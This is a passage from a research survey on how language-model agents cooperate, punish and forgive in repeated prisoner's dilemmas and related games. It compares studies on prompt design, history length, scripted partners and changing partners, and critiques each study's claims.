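Gemini opened with cooperation 46 times out of 50 at x = 1 and 5 times at x = 9. GPT-5 kept opening with cooperation up to x = 9 but restarted it less often after mutual defection, falling from 49 times to 24. GPT-4o mostly stopped restarting cooperation once x rose from 1 to 2, falling from 47 times to 5.

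Claude's answers did not change until x = 10, where cooperation no longer benefits anyone. This made it easy to exploit, because a constant defector averages 5 + x points a round against Forgiver. At x = 9, the defector would earn 14 points a round from Claude's strategy, compared with 10 for cooperating. Llama's tolerance of exploitation was 43 at x = 1, then 13, 30, 17 and 5 at the next four values, with no pattern.

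### Showing the agent one more round

The prompts so far described only the previous round. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds, which raised the number of possible situations from 5 to 21. The extra information changed two of the strategies in opposite directions.

When Claude could see only the previous round, it forgave a defector after a single punishment. When it could see the previous two, it kept defecting if the partner had exploited it and then defected again. A partner that always defected would then face one cooperative move and two defections in each cycle, earning 5, 1 and 1, an average of 2.33 per round. This made Claude's strategy an equilibrium for long games.

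Llama became easier to exploit. From the third round on, it always defected against a partner that had exploited it twice in a row, but it cooperated at least three times in four after a single exploitation, and every time after mutual defection. In the second round, it cooperated only 3 times in 50 with a partner that had exploited it in the first. It also usually kept defecting once it had exploited its partner twice in a row. Over a long game, a constant defector would still score 5, 5 and 1 in each three-round cycle, an average of 3.67, well above the 3 points for cooperating. The same defector averaged only 2.72 against Llama's one-round strategy.

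The two results show that a strategy inferred from one prompt depends on the prompt as well as the model. They don't show that longer histories generally help or hurt cooperation. Adding a sentence about the agent's aims, such as an instruction to exploit the other agent, changed the strategies far more than changing the length of the history did.

### How much a tournament win is worth

Pal and colleagues also computed 15 tournaments among the inferred strategies, covering the baseline, a neutral rewording, and the different stopping probabilities and costs. They report that Claude's strategy won 12 and always finished in the top three, and they describe Forgiver as robustly successful.

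Their supplementary payoff tables show a weaker record for Claude's strategy, which comes first or joint first in seven tournaments and last in two (those with a 50% stopping probability and with x = 9). The margins are often negligible because most of the strategies cooperate with one another from the start. In the baseline tournament, GPT-5's strategy beats Claude's by 14.9793 points to 14.9792, out of a possible 15. Gemini's more suspicious strategy wins the tournaments with large margins, at x = 8, x = 9 and the 50% stopping probability. These results support a narrower claim, that Forgiver does well among cooperators in long games.

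### Newer models in actual play

All five models now have successors, and several of these played in Affonso's ten-round games (April 2026). Besides the rates for each round, Affonso recorded how often a model cooperated after its partner had cooperated and after its partner had defected.

| Model | Cooperates after the partner cooperated | Cooperates after the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
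| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Most of the leading models cooperate conditionally, but the smaller GPT-5 models defect whatever their partner does.

Affonso also sorts the conditional cooperators into "strict reciprocators" close to tit-for-tat, such as the Claude models and GPT-4.1, and "grudge-holders" close to grim trigger, such as the Gemini 3 models. The two percentages don't support that distinction. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect after a partner's defection, but they differ in how they respond when a former defector starts cooperating again. Affonso's first column combines those rounds with rounds of unbroken cooperation. GPT-4.1 also forgave less often than Gemini 3 Pro, which Affonso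 classes as a grudge-holder.

Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 look quite unlike Forgiver. Forgiver cooperates after every mutual defection, so it would cooperate fairly often with a partner that had just defected, but these two models almost never did. Anthropic may have changed its models between versions, but the longer history may be enough to explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 4 had already become less forgiving when Pal and colleagues showed it two rounds instead of one, and Affonso's agents saw every earlier round.

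The results for Llama 3.3 70B, which both studies tested, are harder to reconcile. Pal and colleagues found that it cooperated 99% of the time after its partner cooperated. Affonso found that it did so only 14% of the time, less often than after a defection. Their methods differ in almost every other respect. Affonso let the model's output vary, switched the letters for the two actions at random, announced exactly ten rounds, and pooled ten different games. If Llama's apparent cooperation in Pal and colleagues' study came partly from a preference for the letter L, switching the letters at random would remove that effect. Neither study tested this separately.

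Another way to infer a strategy is to train a classifier on sequences of play. Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, generated noisy games between four standard strategies (always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift), trained classifiers to recognise them, and applied the classifiers to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large. The results depended strongly on whether the prompt was in English or Vietnamese. A classifier can only assign strategies it was trained on, so it would mislabel Forgiver or grim trigger as one of these four. And all of the four except always defect look identical as long as both sides cooperate. Asking a model about each situation directly, as Pal and colleagues did, avoids both problems.

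### Scripted partners that are generous or extortionate

A scripted partner lets the experimenter keep control while the agent faces real consequences for its choices. Jung and colleagues (May 2026) used scripted partners in SODE, a set of tests that also covers reputation and anonymity. They tested three reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think, and two instruction-tuned ones, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 3 12B. Each agent played 50 games against each of four scripts, with the same partner for all 30 rounds of a game and the same payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. The prompt included the number of rounds and an instruction to maximise total score.

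The scripts are zero-determinant strategies, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. They choose their probabilities of cooperating so that the two players' average scores stay in a fixed relation, whatever the other player does. The strongly extortionate script's average score exceeds the 1 point for mutual defection by three times as much as the agent's does. The strongly generous script's average score falls short of the 3 points for mutual cooperation by three times as much as the agent's does. In the mild versions the factor is 1.5.

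SODE has two measures for this test:

- Regime discrimination is the agent's cooperation rate against generous scripts minus its rate against extortionate ones.
- The conditional cooperation drop is its cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after the partner exploited it.

An agent that scores high on both rewards good partners and punishes bad ones. An agent that always cooperates or always defects scores zero on both.

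| Model | Regime discrimination | Conditional cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| *Average of the reasoning models* | *+0.29* | *+0.49* |
| Llama | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| *Average of the instruction-tuned models* | *−0.03* | *−0.07* |

Jung and colleagues conclude that reasoning models adapt to their partner while instruction-tuned models comply passively and are open to exploitation. The gap depends on two reasoning models, since Olmo, which also reasons, discriminated less between partners than Gemma did. With three models in one group and two in the other, the averages are weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

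The measures also reward something the agents were not prompted to do. The scripts' published probabilities imply the following long-run averages for an agent that never changes its action.

| Script | Agent always cooperates | Agent always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| Mild extortion | 2.54 | 1.00 |
| Mild generosity | 3.00 | 1.57 |
| Strong generosity | 3.00 | 2.23 |

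Cooperating earns more points than defecting against all four, including the extortionists. Over 30 rounds with the strong extortionist, an agent that always cooperates can expect about 55 points, while one that always defects gets 30. An agent that cared only about its own total, as instructed in the prompt, would cooperate nearly throughout and score close to zero on discrimination. People tend to refuse extortion, and SODE is meant to measure how closely models resemble people. But a low score doesn't show that a model misunderstood the game, and what Jung and colleagues call passive compliance may even have earned more points.

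### The one-round calculation

The reasoning models' written reasoning shows how they talked themselves out of cooperating. In the third round of one game, Qwen3-8B let p stand for the chance that its partner would cooperate and compared the expected points from its two options:

- cooperating earns 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p
- defecting earns 5 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 4p + 1

Whatever the probability p that the partner cooperates, defecting earns p + 1 more points on average than cooperating, so the agent defected. In the fourteenth round, it estimated p at 0.5 from the partner's record and calculated an expected 3 points for defecting and 1.5 for cooperating.

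The arithmetic is right for a one-shot game, but in a repeated game p in the next round depends on what the agent does now. If the agent defects once against the strongly generous script after a round of mutual cooperation, it earns 5 points instead of 3. The script then cooperates with probability 0.18 instead of 1, so an agent that goes back to cooperating expects 0.55 points in the next round instead of 3. Defecting therefore gains the agent 2 points in one round and loses it 2.45 in the next. The agent had treated p as fixed, although the prompt told it that the same partner would stay for the whole game.

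Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best choice for a single round may not give the highest total over the game. The reminder changed neither the rules nor the payoffs, and the agent already had the goal of maximising its total. With the reminder, Qwen3-8B's discrimination between generous and extortionate partners rose from 0.53 to 0.80, while its conditional cooperation drop barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.91.

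The main table makes the effect look much larger because it compares the 0.80 with 0.29, the average of all three reasoning models. Qwen3-8B was the only one of the three to receive the reminder, so the right comparison is its own score without it, 0.53. Among the instruction-tuned models, only Llama received the reminder, and its score barely changed, from −0.12 to −0.10. The table seems to show a decline there because it again starts from the group average, −0.03.

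Qwen3-8B improved because it kept cooperating with generous partners. Against extortionists, its cooperation collapsed with or without the reminder, although cooperating would have earned more there too. The reminder may have led the model to take later rounds into account, or it may have hinted that the experimenter wanted cooperation. A reminder without that hint, such as a request to estimate the partner's next move after each option, could help separate these explanations.

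### Mistaking a reciprocator for a defector

An agent can also look ahead and still defect if it misjudges what sort of partner it has. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examined this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger relative of SODE's DeepSeek model. The model played 50 games against each of five scripted partners, with the same payoffs. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70% chance of another round, though every game lasted 30 rounds.

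Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about which type of partner it faced and one about whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave to each option rather than a written answer. Comparing the probabilities before any reasoning with those at the end shows what the reasoning contributed.

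| Scripted partner | Probability of the best action before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defects | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Reasoning helped against four partners and hurt against tit-for-tat, the only one that both rewards sustained cooperation and forgives defection. The good result against grim trigger is less impressive than it looks, because the model usually defected early, and after that further defection was the best reply. The model therefore did well against the partners where defection was, or had become, the best reply.

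In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model's final identification of its partner's strategy was wrong, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier in the same reasoning. As mutual defections filled the ten-round history, it increasingly took its partner for a constant defector. Its probability of defecting rose from 0.55 in the first ten rounds to 0.73 in the last ten. In one round, the model's internal activations pointed to the word "exploit" 605 tokens, or word fragments, before the word appeared in its written reasoning, which suggests that a concern about exploitation came before the stated argument. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not intervene on those activations, so their results do not show whether this concern caused the defection.

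Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, reported more flexible behaviour. In a tournament with 240 classical strategies, language-model agents noticed within a few rounds when a partner switched strategy. However, a switch produces new evidence, which continued mutual defection does not. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the prompt contains the same record whether the partner plays tit-for-tat or always defects.

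The agent can tell a tit-for-tat partner from one that always defects only by cooperating once. With a 70% chance of another round, continuing to defect earns an expected 3.33 points. Cooperating now earns an expected 7 points if the partner plays tit-for-tat, because cooperation resumes in the next round, and 2.33 if the partner always defects and the agent goes back to defecting. Cooperating is therefore better if the agent's estimated chance of tit-for-tat is above about 21%. Late in the games, the model's average estimate was 43%, but that average combined games with estimates near 100% and games with estimates near zero.

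## Repeated games between agents: expected length and remembered history

When two language-model agents play each other repeatedly, each decides based on the other's earlier choices. Experimenters have varied the continuation probability δ and the number of past rounds shown in the prompt.

### Early models and a partner that has defected

The first experiments disagreed about how language models treat a partner that has defected. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. This resembles grim trigger, but defecting also earns the most points against a partner that keeps cooperating regardless. Akata and colleagues add that an agent has more reason to forgive if it knows that its partner sometimes makes mistakes.

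Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 against partners that cooperated at random with a set probability. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were forgiving as long as the partner defected less than 30% of the time, while Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the partner always cooperated. Because a random partner does not respond to the model's moves, forgiving it lowers the model's score without making the partner more cooperative.

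### Tournaments with three chances of ending

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, varied the expected length of the game. They entered two copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and ten scripted strategies in a round-robin tournament. They used the payoffs from Pal and colleagues' baseline experiment. The prompt included the probability that the match would end after each round, up to 20 earlier moves and the goal of maximising total score.

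The chance that the game ended after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%, so δ was 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 0.5, so at 0.25 an agent trying to maximise its points should defect from the start. The table shows how often each model cooperated overall and after each result of the previous round.

| Model | Chance of ending | All decisions | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the agent defected | After both defected |
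|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 76.8% | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 87.6% | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 87.1% | 99.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 95.7% | 100% | 16.7% | no cases | no cases |

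Gemini switched to almost constant defection once the game became too short, as the theory recommends. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative. It still reciprocated in the shortest games, defecting in five of the six rounds that came after a partner had exploited it, although Payne and Alloui-Cros call its play there "pure, unconditional cooperation".

GPT-4o mini's overall cooperation rate probably rose because short matches consist mostly of opening moves. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, three quarters of all decisions are first-round decisions, and a tit-for-tat player always cooperates in the first round. The model's mistake was to keep opening with cooperation when its partner would rarely get a chance to return it.

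After each of five phases, the program gave more copies to strategies that scored well and fewer to those that scored badly. In the tournament with the shortest matches, Gemini grew from 2 to 16 of the 24 places, and GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase. The remaining 8 places went to a version of tit-for-tat that opens with a defection.

The models had to explain each move, and Gemini's explanations were consistent with its behaviour. When the match had a 25% chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of the sampled decisions where it mentioned how long the match might last and in 81.6% of those where it did not. In the shortest games it mentioned the ending in 146 of 148 sampled explanations, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-4o mini. Ten explanations are too few to characterise GPT-4o mini, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

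Most partners in these tournaments were scripts. A final tournament was closer to play between agents. It had four copies each of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, a player that picks moves at random and a script that infers its partner's strategy. When each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, the three models cooperated in 93% to 96% of decisions. After a partner exploited them, Claude cooperated 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%.

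Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute Gemini's higher cooperation to its recognising more sophisticated opponents. But the prompt did not identify the opponents, and there were fewer defectors to punish. GPT-4o mini's forgiveness also tripled from the 15.5% it showed against mostly scripted partners, with the same chance of the game ending. As in Affonso's study, these rates depend on the opponents a model meets.

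### Random and fixed endings, compared with people

A longer game gives agents more rounds to build trust and a stronger reason to cooperate. To separate these effects, an experimenter can compare a game that may continue by chance with one that has a known last round and the same expected length. Pedro Dal Bó (2005) did this with people, and Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) repeated his experiment with language models in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*.

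The experiment used four copies each of GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The program divided the 24 agents into two groups and paired each agent with members of the other group, never the same one twice. The partner stayed fixed within a match. The prompt described the agent as a UCLA undergraduate taking part in a research project. It stated either that the match would continue with probability 0, 0.5 or 0.75 after each round, or that it would last exactly 1, 2 or 4 rounds. Half of the sessions ran the lengths in reverse order, so that learning from one length to the next would not distort the comparison.

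| Expected rounds | People, random ending | People, fixed ending | Difference | Models, random ending | Models, fixed ending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2% | 10.3% | −1.2 | 33.3% | 16.2% | +17.2 |
| 2 | 27.4% | 10.1% | +17.3 | 38.4% | 21.4% | +17.0 |
| 4 | 37.6% | 21.4% | +16.2 | 37.8% | 24.0% | +13.9 |

People cooperated more as the probability of another round (δ) rose, and they treated a game with no chance of continuing like any other one-round game. Overall, the models' cooperation hardly changed with δ. They cooperated more when the game had a random ending, even if δ was zero, so they were reacting to how the ending was described rather than to the chance of future rounds.

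The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Random, δ = 0 | Random, δ = 0.5 | Random, δ = 0.75 | Fixed, 1 round | Fixed, 2 rounds | Fixed, 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 99% | 38% | 25% | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 65% | 66% | 25% | 38% | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 48% | 37% | 22% | 38% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 14% | 13% | 25% | 21% |
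| o1 | 3% | 9% | 4% | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The gap in one-round games comes almost entirely from the two Claude models. The other four averaged about 9% under both descriptions, close to the human figures. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 cooperated more when δ rose from 0 to 0.5, as people did, but less at 0.75 than at 0.5. Each model made only 32 decisions in each one-round condition, so differences of a few points mean little.

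The payoffs were 65 for mutual cooperation, 35 for mutual defection, 100 for exploiting a partner and 10 for being exploited. Grim trigger can therefore sustain cooperation only if δ is at least 35/65, or about 0.54, and only the longest random-ending games had a δ that high. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 defected even in those games. This was not necessarily a mistake against these opponents, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always cooperated and so must rarely have punished a defection.

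Not every study controls for length this way. Singh compared 50 fixed rounds with games that had a 5% chance of ending after each round, which last only 20 rounds on average. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) matches the lengths and sets δ above the level each game needs for cooperation to be an equilibrium, having calculated that level in advance.

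Other experiments also suggest that gradual changes in δ matter little to models. Tewolde and colleagues found that δ had little effect on repeated play in CoopEval, and Pal and colleagues got the same answers from Claude Sonnet 4 at every stopping probability. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Kasberger and colleagues in which two GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates largely regardless of δ. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, however, most models, especially the reasoning ones, cooperated more as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.99. Like Gemini's switch to defection at 0.25, this suggests that some models change their play when the future barely matters, even if they treat a game of five expected rounds much like one of a hundred.

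### Longer histories and falling cooperation

The amount of history in the prompt has had larger effects. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven open models play copies of themselves in the four games of CoopEval. The agents were told that there was a 99% chance of another round with the same partner and that they should maximise their long-run total. Games ran for up to 500 rounds. Before each choice, the agents saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds and reasoned in writing. Liu and colleagues ran each setting three times.

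Most models usually defected when they saw no history, even though the prompt mentioned future rounds. Without a record, neither side can punish defection. A record of one or two rounds usually raised cooperation sharply, but longer records often lowered it again, a pattern Liu and colleagues call the memory curse. The table gives cooperation rates with 2 and 80 rounds of history in view.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
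|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% → 100% | 74% → 53% | 70% → 35% | 51% → 10% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% → 21% | 44% → 5% | 42% → 3% | 29% → 3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% → 100% | 75% → 4% | 93% → 13% | 93% → 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 51% → 7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% → 100% | 83% → 46% | 99% → 100% | 45% → 2% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% → 85% | 75% → 50% | 25% → 17% | 38% → 35% |
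| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% → 100% | 99% → 98% | 89% → 8% | 98% → 98% |

Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as cursed and 10 as immune. Cooperation fell by more than half in 11 of the cursed combinations but by only 3 points in another, Mistral's trust game. Liu and colleagues define immunity as at least 95% cooperation at every history length, but the immune combinations meet this threshold only with histories of two or more rounds, and even then Qwen's trust game fell to 90% at ten rounds.

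Immunity also depends as much on the game as on the model. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma whenever it had any history, but its cooperation collapsed in the other three games. In most of the immune settings, cooperation stayed at or very near 100% throughout, so a longer history showed the agents almost entirely cooperation.

Liu and colleagues argue instead that the stronger models notice evidence of defection and override it, since up to about 90% of their reasoning texts mention defection. But an agent can mention defection while weighing its options, even if no partner has defected against it.

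### Why remembering more can make trust harder to repair

Reciprocity needs only a short memory, as the arithmetic for CoopEval's three-round histories showed. With a 99% chance of another round, even two rounds of punishment take away nearly twice what a defector gained. Remembering 80 rounds isn't necessary for deterrence, and it keeps every mistake in the history for much longer.

Suppose two agents have defected against each other for 20 rounds and one of them starts cooperating. If its partner sees only the last two rounds, the partner will see nothing but cooperation from the agent after two rounds. If the partner sees the last 80, the agent has to cooperate 80 times in a row before its last defection is out of view, and the partner may exploit it in each of those rounds. Few agents will keep cooperating for that long.

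With two rounds of history in the trust game, Gemma switched to cooperation to break a run of defections. With 80 rounds, it kept defecting and wrote that no change was warranted "given the opponent's unwavering behavior", though its opponent was a copy of the same model with the same history. With 20 rounds of history, GPT-OSS-20B decided in its written reasoning to contribute to the public good only after both other players had contributed together. If all three copies follow that rule, none of them contributes first.

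Liu and colleagues then paired an agent that saw 2 rounds of history with a copy that saw 80. In a separate experiment, they replaced most of an 80-round history with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The figures below are cooperation rates in the trust game.

| Model | Both see 2 rounds | Both see 80 rounds | Mixed pair: agent seeing 2 | Mixed pair: agent seeing 80 | Both see 80, of which 78 invented |
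|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 38.0% | 17.7% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 22.3% | 5.3% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.1% | 6.1% | 32.2% | 12.9% | 97.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45.2% | 2.0% | 32.3% | 4.2% | 87.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 40.7% | 30.5% | 45.4% |

In every mixed pair, the agent with the longer memory cooperated less than its partner. For four of the five models, the agent with the shorter memory cooperated less than it would have with a partner like itself.

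Results were more mixed for groups of three in the public goods game. Putting one long-memory agent with two short-memory ones cut GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation from 47% to 28% but raised Llama 4 Scout's from 83% to 89%. Liu and colleagues conclude that a single long-memory agent spreads distrust through the group, but Llama 4 Scout's increase does not fit that conclusion.

The invented histories rule out the explanation that models simply handle long prompts badly, because cooperation recovered even though the prompt still listed 80 rounds. It also exceeded the level that the same models reached with only two real rounds in view, so a long record raises cooperation when it is a good one. The effect faded as Liu and colleagues restored more of the real rounds, and most of it was gone with 40 real rounds.

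In the traveler's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3% of the time after an invented history that mixed rounds of full cooperation with rounds of full defection, compared with 42% after an all-cooperative history. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout cooperated fully after both histories.

Conditional cooperation can explain much of this, but not how the bad record arose between two copies of a model that had good reason to cooperate. A stray defection at the start may be enough to cause it. Results varied far more between runs when the agents saw long histories. With 40 rounds of history, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the traveler's dilemma averaged 34% with a standard deviation of 47 points, which is consistent with one run of nearly full cooperation and two in which cooperation collapsed.

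Liu and colleagues propose that long histories shift a model's attention from the future to the past. In 378,000 reasoning texts, they counted forward-looking terms such as "long-term" and "signal" and backward-looking or defensive terms such as "pattern" and "exploit". When models could see 80 past rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the matches in the immune settings and 34% in the cursed ones. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, words about cooperation became 57% less frequent as the visible history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, while words about risk and betrayal hardly changed. These counts don't show whether the change in language causes defection or results from it, because an agent in a long run of mutual defection has less cooperation to write about.

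Written reasoning seemed to make the problem worse. When Liu and colleagues asked for only the action, with 80 rounds in view, cooperation was higher in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in 4 and the same in 7. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time in the trust game without written reasoning and 7% with it. But Gemma's contributions to the public good fell from 53% to zero without written reasoning, so leaving it out does not reliably help.

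*How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (2026) also found that memory lowers cooperation. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash moved around a two-dimensional space and played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Without memory they formed stable cooperative clusters. Even a minimal memory drastically reduced cooperation, and with longer memories the agents ended up scattered and defecting. They also described their memories more negatively as the memories grew. In Li and Shirado's tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash had cooperated in 96 of 100 one-shot games, so it may not have needed any history to cooperate, in which case remembering past games could only give it reasons to stop.

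People may have the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which human players cooperated less when their memory of past rounds was too long. Liu and colleagues tested small and medium-sized open models, all less capable than the leading models of late 2026. Tewolde and colleagues tested newer models in CoopEval and found that the number of rounds shown made little difference to repeated play.

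### Training a model to look ahead

To test whether forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 1,751 reasoning texts from the public goods game. They chose texts that focused on long-term consequences, regardless of the action that followed. With 80 rounds in view, cooperation in the public goods game rose from 50% to 100%. It also rose in three games the model had not trained on, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. The model's scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding barely changed.

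The training may have done more to teach the model to cooperate than to look ahead. Of the texts that passed the filter for forward-looking language, 98% ended in a cooperative choice, and the tuned model cooperated more at every history length, including the shortest. In the trust game with only two rounds of history visible, its cooperation rate rose from 38% to 92%. Liu and colleagues present the training as a test of their explanation, not as a practical fix.

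The tuned model was also tested only against copies of itself, so nobody knows whether it would still punish a partner that exploited it. More cooperation doesn't always benefit an agent's users, because repeat partners can start cooperating in ways that break the rules they were given.

A simpler remedy would be to show the agent less history or a summary of it, which Liu and colleagues leave for future work.

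### People playing GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos studied how GPT-5.2 plays with people in a laboratory experiment between March and June 2026. Their 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Most played with GPT-5.2 and had no chat, one chat at the start of each game, or a chat before every round. The rest played with another participant and chatted before every round.

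Anwar and Georgalos found that people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds without a chat, 84% with one chat and 85% with a chat before every round. With a chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with a human partner, but the gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three games. The comparison is rough because the two groups played in different laboratories and had chats of different lengths.

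GPT-5.2 defected in nearly every one-shot game in CoopEval, but it opened with cooperation in at least 98% of its repeated games with people when there was no chat. When cooperation broke down in those games, the person had defected first 99.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 then punished by defecting for 2.4 rounds on average, and in about 60% of cases it kept defecting until the game ended. About 90% of its play in these games fit tit-for-tat, so much of the long punishment may have been a response to people who kept defecting.

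## The same models with fixed partners and with changing ones

When GPT-5.2 played people in the laboratory, the same two players stayed together throughout each game. An agent trading in a marketplace would more often deal with changing partners. To measure how much of a model's cooperation depends on keeping the same partner, researchers have to test the same model with both fixed and changing partners.

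Four studies compare the same models with fixed and with changing partners, at least in part. CoopEval, whose one-shot games nearly all ended in defection, has versions with one partner and with many. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with the people in an experiment by Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), which had fixed and shuffled partners. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) measured agents' first moves against a partner they know nothing about. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets in which customers sometimes could recognise a seller and sometimes could not.

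| | Player can see what this partner did before | Player cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| **Same partner or same group throughout** | CoopEval, repeated game; Gao and Raffo, fixed partner; Montero-Porras and colleagues, fixed partner; Erlei and Meub, sellers with stable labels | Erlei and Meub, sellers with reshuffled labels |
| **Partner changes** | CoopEval, both reputation versions | Gao and Raffo, shuffled partner; Montero-Porras and colleagues, shuffled partner; Tonini and Galke, first move of each match |

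SODE's test with a stranger's public score, by Jung and colleagues, also belongs in the bottom left cell. CoopEval changes the partner but keeps the record, so it stays in the left column. Erlei and Meub's repeated markets keep the same group and vary only recognition, so they stay in the top row. Gao and Raffo's comparison changes both the partner and the record, so it runs from the top left cell to the bottom right.

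### What changing partners cost in CoopEval

Tewolde and colleagues ran the repeated game and two reputation versions with the same six models and four dilemmas. In the reputation versions, the program draws new partners at random every round. The simpler version lists only the current partner's last three rounds. The longer one adds earlier records of that partner's former partners, and of their former partners in turn.

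On a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation), the models averaged 0.587 with the same partner, 0.321 with changing partners and simple records, and 0.227 with changing partners and chained records.

| Game | Played once | Same partner | Changing partners, simple records | Changing partners, chained records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
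| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| *Average* | *0.072* | *0.587* | *0.321* | *0.227* |

The order is the same in all four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the scores are also cooperation rates, so agents cooperated 77% of the time with a fixed partner and 41% with changing ones. In the traveler's dilemma, records did not help, and agents with changing partners earned slightly less than agents that played only once. With simple records, most of the cooperation in the trust game remained when partners changed.

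These scores depend heavily on how the agents play the first few rounds. Tewolde and colleagues ran every game for 15 rounds, rather than ending it at random, and weighted each round's payoff by the chance that the game would have lasted that long. At δ = 0.8, the first three rounds make up half of the score. In the first round of the reputation versions, nobody has a record, and all the models except the two versions of Gemini defected between 50% and 100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also defected often in the first round of those two games when they knew their partner would stay.

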